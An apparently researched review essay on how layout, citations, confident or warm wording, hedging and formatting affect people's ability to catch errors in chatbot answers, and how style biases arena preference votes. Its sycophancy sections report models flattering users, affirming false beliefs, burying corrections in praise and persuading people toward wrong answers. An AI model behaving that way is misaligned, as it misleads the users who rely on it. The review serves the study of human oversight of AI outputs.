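Layout can affect both whether readers notice a mistake and where they think it is. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 students to find planted errors in solutions that GPT-5 had written in six layouts. An explicit plan followed by its execution got the most votes for most helpful layout (26%). But when a solution in this layout contained an error, only 57.1% of the students who marked a step as wrong chose the right one, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step text. Students also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions with a plan, compared with 7.7% of those in plain text.

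### Six layouts of the same problem

The researchers assigned each student to school arithmetic, logic puzzles or questions that combine facts from several texts. Each student worked on three problems but looked for errors in only one. They saw that problem solved in all six layouts, in random order. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and the rest were correct. For each solution, the student could select a step as faulty, answer "No error" or answer "I cannot determine".

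| Layout | Votes for most helpful | Faulty solutions flagged | Right step, when students named one | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then execution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
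| Ordered sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Students noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every layout, flagging 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions if "I cannot determine" counts as a flag. They missed one of 24 faulty solutions with a plan and two of 24 with plain text, so the plan did not make them accept more wrong solutions. Their d′ for telling faulty solutions from correct ones comes to about 2.6 with the plan and 2.8 with plain text, but that difference is not meaningful with only one or two misses in each group.

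These detection rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because students saw several solutions to the same problem, only some of which contained the error, and could notice that they differed. Someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot has no other version to compare it with.

Students found the faulty step in 12 of the 24 faulty solutions with a plan layout, compared with 21 of the 24 in plain text. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. When trying to repair an answer, a reader who blames a sound step may change it and leave the real mistake in place.

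The judgements were not fully independent, though, because several students judged each faulty solution. For the questions that combine facts from texts, the researchers planted errors only in the sub-question and template layouts, so the results for plain text and for the plan each depend on only six faulty solutions. One or two errors in hard-to-spot places could account for much of the gap. There is some sign that the errors were not equally clear. Of the 12 students who found the right step in the plan layout, none correctly named the type of error, while 10 of the 21 who found it in plain text did.

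Each layout came from a different prompt, so the solutions may also have differed in length, wording and level of detail, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. In the plan prompt, for example, GPT-5 was told to extract the relevant variables and pay attention to its calculations, while in the plain-text prompt it was only told to think step by step. The experiment therefore compares six ways of producing a solution, and we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from layout.

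Structure alone doesn't explain the pattern. The sub-question layout is also highly structured, breaking the problem into smaller questions and answering them in order, and students who named a step there were right 90.5% of the time. Direct answers have less structure than plain step-by-step text, yet students found the right step only 60% of the time. The experiment did not test why, but one reason may be that a plan describes each step in one place and calculates it in another, so readers have to match the two, whereas the sub-question layout keeps each question next to its answer.

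The mismatch between what students liked and what helped them is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. The plan beat plain text by only 13 votes to 11. When Lim and colleagues asked which layout made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, students most often chose sub-questions (13 votes) and plain text (10), the two layouts in which they did best. False alarms for the plan and plain text differed by only three judgements.

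Any visible reasoning seemed to make students less inclined to check. On a separate problem, they rated whether they would verify the solution before using it, from 1 ("definitely") to 5 (not at all). Direct answers averaged 1.84, and layouts that showed reasoning averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. These are stated intentions, and the study did not measure whether students followed them.

### When only the markup changes

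A cleaner test would keep every word the same and change only the markup. *HoT* (2025) comes closest. It introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a model marks the key facts in a question and highlights the parts of its answer that use them. The researchers took 60 correct and 60 incorrect highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions and made a copy of each without the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted or only plain answers. Each student judged ten answers, with a two-minute limit for each.

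| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79% | 28% | 1.39 | 62 seconds |
| Highlighted | 84% | 45% | 1.14 | 47 seconds |

With highlights, students accepted 17 percentage points more of the wrong answers. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between students, this increase has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point increase for right answers could easily be due to chance.

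It is less clear whether the highlights also made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If highlights had only made students more willing to accept answers, we would expect them to accept about 35% of the wrong ones, but they accepted 45%. However, the drop in d′, a measure of how well students told right from wrong answers, is about 0.25 with a standard error of roughly 0.3, so it could be due to chance. The safest reading is that highlights led students to accept more wrong answers, possibly only because they became more willing to accept any answer.

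The students also decided about a quarter faster. The study did not track what they read, but they may have read mainly the highlighted words and skipped the reasoning between them. That reasoning can contain a calculation error even if every highlighted fact is accurate.

Highlights could still be worthwhile with an accurate model. At these rates, readers with highlights make more correct judgements overall when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, they would miss about 9 more errors but wrongly reject about 54 fewer correct answers, and they would save time. Highlights would then do more harm than good only if missing one error were worse than about six needless rejections.

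Unlike headings, bullet points, bold text and tables, highlights show which facts the model used. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only those other kinds of formatting, keeps the claims fixed and measures whether people catch errors. Friedman and colleagues also note that comparatively little research has examined structure such as paragraphs or bullet points. The common belief that bullet points and headings hide mistakes rests on experiments that changed other things as well or did not measure error detection.

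The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. A list often drops words such as "because" and "so", and a reader is less likely to question an inference that isn't spelled out. In the invented pricing answer, the list places +20% above −20%, which makes the two changes look equal. A table with a row for each stage might make the error easier to notice, because it would include the price after the rise, 120, and a reader who saw that number might realise that the fall is 20% of a larger amount. But the 120 is an additional claim, so the table changes the content as well as the presentation. Experiments on layout will often have this problem, because some layouts have places for information that others leave out.

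### Citations and trust

There is more research on citations, but most of it measures trust instead of error detection. In the largest experiment, from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

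References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. These effects are small, since individual trust ratings typically varied by more than a point. The headline significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because each person rated nine answers and the main analysis did not adjust for the similarity of one person's ratings. The researchers also ran a test that randomly reassigned participants to groups, which gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing.

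To test whether reference quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one reference in each of seven answers, using a broken link in five and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Participants saw some answers with the bad reference and others with the original references. The bad reference lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.01, so one bad reference might still have cancelled up to half of the gain from having references.

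Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are broken or invented. This slightly overstates their finding, because they changed only one reference in each answer and didn't test how people would react if every reference were false. A broken link also looks normal until someone clicks it. When answers had references, participants made about one extra click for every three answers and spent about six seconds longer on each answer. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad reference did not detectably change their trust in that answer either.

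Two of the nine answers contained errors that readers could have caught by checking the references. The answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The answer on adult vaccines recommended a booster for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine answer. Results for single questions may not be reliable, so these two are only weak evidence that citations make an error more convincing.

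Another experiment included citations unrelated to the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

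People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. This second result differs from Li and Aral's, perhaps because every citation in the random-citation answers was irrelevant and readers could see its web address by hovering over its number. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are.

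Participants checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and a check could mean just looking at the address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). This fits the idea that a bad citation stops raising trust once someone looks at it. But participants chose when to check, and they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

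The effect of citations also depends on the kind of question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two answers, then to choose again after seeing the same pair with an added explanation. Showing sources increased trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. For subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. People's choices did not always match the quality of the answers.

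Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Kim and colleagues compared how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They found that links to real sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, so citations can help readers catch errors as well as reassure them.

### What evaluators rewarded

People assigned to judge answers can be misled by the same cues. The three evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues tended to favour answers that were long, formally structured and full of references, whatever the references' quality. In the second round, they sometimes marked an answer down for having few sources and were more satisfied when the list was long. They often gave positive scores to answers whose references were outdated, irrelevant or inaccessible.

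Several questions in the third round concerned things that do not exist. Asked about an invented UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes pieced together from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported this, although the form asked them to report errors. In another answer, Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels. It cited credible sources on related topics, but none concerned the summit, so a reader who checked only whether the sources were real would have found nothing wrong.

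The evaluators were researchers who knew the purpose of the study, so inexperience with AI is an unlikely explanation. But no one compared the same answer with and without its references, and longer answers differed from shorter ones in many other ways. Evaluators also disagreed widely, giving one answer about a travel schedule the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance. They sometimes gave low scores to accurate answers with credible sources. Ding and colleagues varied the number of citations and found that five were no better than one, so the number may matter less than the evaluators' comments suggest.

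### Documents, code and tools

A chatbot's output can also look finished because it is a complete document or a working program rather than a chat message. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or a similar output in 1,209 of them. An automated classifier recorded whether users showed each of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI.

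| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced such an output |
|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Refining the work over several messages | +9.7 points |

With samples of this size, the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops in checking, especially the largest. People gave Claude more instructions but checked the results less, at least in the conversation.

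Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished when it looks finished, but offers two other explanations. People may ask for polished outputs when factual precision matters less than appearance or function, as in designing a user interface. Or they may check the work outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. This is especially plausible for code, where running a program is often a better check than asking Claude to justify it. Users could also have checked facts against their own knowledge without writing anything in the chat.

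The extra instructions might account for part of the largest fall. Someone who has already explained the goal, described the format and given examples has less reason to point out later that Claude is missing context.

The fall in questioning when Claude produced a document, code or a tool is harder to dismiss because users were more likely to refine the work over several messages in those conversations. Across all the conversations, users who did this were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not, so we might have expected questioning to rise. Anthropic did not record whether the outputs contained errors, so we cannot tell from its data whether users missed more of them. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same faulty work in a rough and a finished form, and count the checks they make outside the chat as well as inside it.

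## Do confident, expert-sounding or warm answers hide errors?

Researchers have separately studied how assertive an answer sounds, how difficult its vocabulary is, whether it admits doubt, and how warm it is towards the reader. The strongest evidence is that people follow fewer wrong answers when some answers open by admitting uncertainty. Difficult vocabulary has no clear effect on whether people catch factual errors, and warmth seems to make people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

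### Assertive and difficult wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound authoritative or cautious, or use either technical language or words suited to a child. One group of online raters marked errors in the answers and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Other groups rated overall quality and tone. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

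| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowd | Factual errors marked by authors | Smallest share the crowd can have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

We calculated the last column, assuming that the authors were right and that every error the crowd marked was real. If the crowd also marked some correct answers as wrong, it missed even more errors than we calculated.

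The authors found about twice as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowd raters marked fewer than a third as many in the assertive ones. The raters also missed more cases where an assertive answer misrepresented information in the request. They marked this error in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the authors marked it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. This is especially bad for preference labels because the answers with more errors also look more accurate.

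The authors' figures come from small samples. Their percentages match counts of 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 12 in 59 written without a tone instruction. The gap between crowd and authors is 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a standard error of about 8, so some difference is probably real. The gap is only 6 points wider for assertive answers than for those written without a tone instruction, which could easily be chance. The study is therefore better evidence that cautious wording exposes errors than that extra assertiveness hides them.

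Complex language did not make crowd raters miss more factual errors. They marked about as many in complex answers as in simple ones, while the authors found somewhat fewer in complex answers, so the gap between raters and authors was, if anything, smaller. The raters did overlook repetition in complex answers, marking it in 3.2% of them when the authors marked it in 15.2%. But product descriptions and how-to guides are not very technical, and jargon may still hide errors in law or medicine, where a reader may not know what a claim means.

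The instructions also changed what the answers claimed. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe if told to be assertive, but if told to be cautious, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Of the cautious answers, 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary answers. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison.

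The authors also knew their own hypothesis when they acted as the experts, and all five models are now old. The paper gives totals for the crowd and the authors but not how often the two groups marked the same answers, so we can't calculate d′. Raters marked more errors in cautious answers even though these had fewer, which looks like a change in how readily they accepted answers. We don't know whether they also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

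### What quality scores reward

Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The rating form may have inflated the first correlation because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a rater could reasonably call a good answer persuasive without being swayed by its tone.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. They conclude that a single preference score under-represents factual accuracy. However, crowdworkers marked the errors, and the later experiment showed that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. The small effect could therefore mean that raters cared little about factual errors, or that nobody noticed them.

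First impressions probably played a part too. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that a model had written for a different question. Raters marked these as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than usual, although being off topic doesn't make an answer either of these. Raters may have decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors.

Answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models' answers of the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Command 52B's answers sounded less assertive at the same rated quality, so an answer doesn't have to sound certain to score well.

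### Adding a doubt to the same answer

In a separate experiment from the one with Theta, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) changed much less of the text. They gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of "yes" or "no". One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of the answer stayed the same, and hedges were as common on right answers as on wrong ones.

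| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |

With first-person hedges, people followed about 15 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and no fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy over all eight questions rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant increase. With impersonal hedges, it rose to 67.9%, which was not statistically significant. The d′ values we calculated are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis that split only eight questions into those with right and wrong answers.

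Discrimination improved even though the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, possibly because seeing doubt on some answers made people more careful with all of them. In the first-person group, people followed 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge.

A first-person hedge mainly made people less likely to accept any single answer, whether right or wrong. Agreement fell from 56% to 48% for wrong answers and from about 93% to 89% for right ones, while d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart, stayed at about 1.3. People also reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, so part of the benefit probably came from checking. If they couldn't have checked, hedges might only have made them reject more answers of both kinds.

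At these rates, first-person hedges would also lower the accuracy an AI needs for people to do better with it than without it, from about 75% with no hedges to 58%. But people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. A company that optimises for user approval could therefore end up removing the wording that helped most.

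The phrase that opens an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages the paper lists are multiples of four, which is consistent with 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

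### Do models express doubt in the right places?

The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that hedges help readers when they match the model's internal confidence, but in practice they often don't. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. They scored how assertive its explanations sounded, using a model they had trained on human ratings, and compared the scores with GPT-4's internal certainty. The two were only weakly related, and explanations often sounded assertive when internal certainty was low. The study did not test whether readers missed errors as a result.

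More recent figures also show a weak link between hedging and error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would catch about a quarter of the errors but also reject one in nine correct answers. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by wording alone was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

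Models were no better at marking their guesses when a question left out necessary context, such as which person or place it was about. Their answers to such questions were wrong 52% of the time, but only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. Without such a note, readers may not realise that the model has answered a different question from the one they meant.

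An experiment with 210 people suggests that sounding unsure isn't enough to help people detect errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read a worker's messages in a puzzle task and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the worker was to have placed the right piece.

| Type of message | Average confidence it conveyed | Rating of right placements minus rating of wrong ones |
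|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| With a description | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| With the model's own hedges | 56.6 | 8.8 |

The last two types sounded about equally unsure, but readers told right placements from wrong ones much better with the first of the two. Descriptions helped without making the messages sound less confident, presumably because readers could compare the descriptions with the instruction. Each condition had only about 42 people, and the comparison with the model's own hedges was exploratory.

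Showing uncertainty can even increase trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of displaying it. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Another display led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on it to show when an answer needed checking.

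### The same answer in a warmer tone

Warmth and agreement often occur together, but an emoji or a compliment changes only how an answer is presented, whereas telling users that their mistaken belief is right changes what the answer claims. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy, though many also use the word for flattery.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came close to testing warmth alone. They took neutral answers from GPT-4.1 and had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite them, adding emojis, emotional language, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer. Each of 199 people saw either warm or neutral answers to six multiple-choice questions. About half the answers were wrong, and participants could check them with any website or chatbot.

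Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong (a log-odds coefficient of 0.72, p = 0.030) and increased them almost as much when it was right (0.66, p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first result and conclude that warmth increases overreliance, which means following wrong AI answers. The first result is just below the usual significance threshold and the second just above it, but this does not show that warmth acts differently on right and wrong answers, because the coefficients differ by only 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. The results fit acceptance bias, although the study is too small to rule out that warmth also makes people substantially worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

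Warmth had no significant effect on how often people chose the correct option, either overall or when the chatbot was wrong. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one, so less agreement doesn't always mean better accuracy. Warmth also didn't detectably change whether people checked other sources. Checking varied widely between participants, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

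Another weakness is that the estimates adjust for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which the researchers measured after participants had read the answers. If warmth changed those opinions, the adjustment could hide part of its effect or distort it. The warm versions were also longer because of the added opening and closing.

### Do people notice flattery and agreement?

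People often miss sycophancy even when they know that chatbots can be sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on a technical problem with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability, and most did not notice the sycophancy. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. None reported that the chatbot's agreement had led them to rely on it too much. Yet when asked about chatbots in general, half of the participants described them changing their answers to agree with the user.

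*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected accounts from people who had noticed flattery in ChatGPT. Some recognised stock praise, such as calling a question "absolutely phenomenal". Others asked about work whose quality they already knew, presented it as someone else's, or gave the same request to another chatbot. These methods seem sensible, but accounts from people who noticed the flattery can't show how many others missed it.

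Flattery may also help a chatbot talk people into a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant told to defend a particular answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Arguing for the correct answer made the assistant more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

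Of the persuasive strategies Jones and colleagues examined in the conversations, flattery was the most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, and an assistant may praise people because they have already started to agree. The experiment also didn't compare the same argument with and without flattery, which would be needed to show that flattery hides errors.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with different personas. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the persona that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and a strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. In two studies with about 400 people altogether, participants found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the ordinary model, which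 suggests that extra agreement gains little approval. Participants were discussing policy opinions or getting feedback on emails, so their ratings measure approval and not how well they catch factual errors.

Sycophancy also affects moral judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered conflicts in which most outsiders thought the user was in the wrong. Those who got an affirming answer judged the user's behaviour more favourably than those who got a critical one. But the answers gave different verdicts, so the effect can't be attributed to tone.

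Warm models may also make more errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised error rates by 6.8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 12.1 points when users expressed both emotion and a false belief. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame. Neither finding shows whether readers overlook more of the errors. If warmth makes models wrong more often and people more willing to agree with them, users would see more wrong answers and accept a larger share of them.

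### Corrections buried in agreement

A model can also give the right information in a way that leaves a user's mistake in place. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements into requests for study resources or academic papers and analysed the replies of seven models in five languages. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies, but 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, which usually came first. Replies averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up two or three of them.

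The researchers then showed 300 English, German and Chinese speakers real model replies and asked them, before and after reading, how accurate the false statements were. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, readers judged the statement inaccurate in fewer than half of the final ratings.

| Type of reply | False statements rated inaccurate, English speakers | False statements rated inaccurate, German speakers |
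|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Chinese speakers responded differently, and only replies that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly significantly lowered their belief in it. This could reflect different expectations about politeness, but the Chinese participants were also more educated, and with three languages and four types of reply, each group had only about 25 people. It would be premature to recommend a different style for each language.

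This experiment measured whether readers picked up a model's correction of a false belief, which is different from catching the model's own errors. All the statements were false, so the experiment can't show whether explicit refutations help people tell true from false or just make them more doubtful. Participants also had to list search terms from each reply, which may have drawn their attention away from the correction. People who ask a chatbot for study resources are often also focused on a task other than checking whether their beliefs are true.

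## How much of a preference vote is about presentation?

People who vote between two AI answers tend to pick the longer, more heavily formatted one, and correcting for this tendency can move a model dozens of places in a ranking. The number of these votes that involve a missed error is much harder to estimate, because a longer answer may win by being more complete, and few vote datasets record which answer was correct.

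### How votes become ratings

Many published votes come from arenas, which are websites where a user asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arenas usually convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each AI model a strength, β:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses. The difference β_A − β_B is the logarithm of A's odds (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing), so two equally strong models each win half the time. Arenas often rescale the strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that using one score per model misstates the odds between closely related models, although correcting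 for this barely changes their order.

Style control adds a term for each difference in presentation:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f)

Here Δ_f measures, in standard deviations, how much more of a feature f (such as length or bold text) A's answer has than B's. The coefficient γ_f estimates how strongly that difference is associated with winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. Researchers often convert γ_f into a percentage change in the odds, e^γ − 1, which can make the effect sound larger than it is. In an even match the odds are 1, so a 19% rise gives odds of 1.19, or a 54% chance of winning (1.19 / 2.19).

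Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and its answers always have one standard deviation more bold text. A's raw rating is then 35 points higher. If that much extra bold text is associated with 19% higher odds of winning, it accounts for 30 of those points. A's adjusted lead is 5 points, so we would expect it to win about 51% of votes between equally formatted answers. The calculation is the same whether the bold text misled voters or helped them follow a better answer.

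In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced this adjustment at the best-known arena, now run by Arena (formerly LMArena). It covered length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. Each difference was divided by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than formatting. Li and colleagues acknowledged that longer answers may also be better, for example when they work through a reasoning problem step by step.

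Style control has been that leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that also adjusts for loading time.

### A study of 137,293 French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed many more features of presentation. They took their votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, and kept 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. Their ratings cover 116 models. They measured only the text that the user could see when voting, leaving out later turns and hidden reasoning.

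They estimated how strongly each formatting feature correlates with winning, first alone and then alongside the others. In a joint model, they also included length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The percentages below are changes in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | Joint model | Chance of winning an even match (joint model) |
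|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within each stretch of 50 words. Voters can see bold text at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. Variety may partly reflect content, because an answer that makes more specific points needs more specific words.

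These features are weak predictors of who will win a particular vote. The joint model, which also took into account which models wrote the answers, picked the winner in only 64.2% of the votes that the researchers used to fit it, compared with about 50% for guessing. With formatting but no length or language features, the figure was 63.5%. Most of what decides a single vote must therefore be something else, such as the content of the answers or the user's taste.

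Length mattered much more among shorter answers. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred when answers were shorter than the median, and 6.3% higher odds when they were longer. We would expect this if length is often a proxy for completeness, since a short answer is more likely to leave out something the user needs. But a difference in length may also be easier to notice between short answers.

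Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues may influence voters less once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. However, users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

### Longer answers in other collections

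In a newer study, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked visitors to a conference and a website to compare the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The 72% figure does not adjust for which chatbot wrote each answer, and some of the weaker chatbots were very terse. The lowest-rated one kept 21% of its answers under 150 characters, which is often too short to be useful. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) quotes figures from 2024 showing that people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in older preference datasets. The paper adds that reward models trained on such data amplify this imbalance.

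After the first round of voting, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Its deficit against NVIDIA's own chatbot, which was built from the same base model, shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Another chatbot gained 98 points with little change in length. Longer answers can therefore come with other improvements that voters value, although an adjustment as simple as style control may not remove the whole effect of such a large change in length.

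### Why bold text, lists and length are hard to separate

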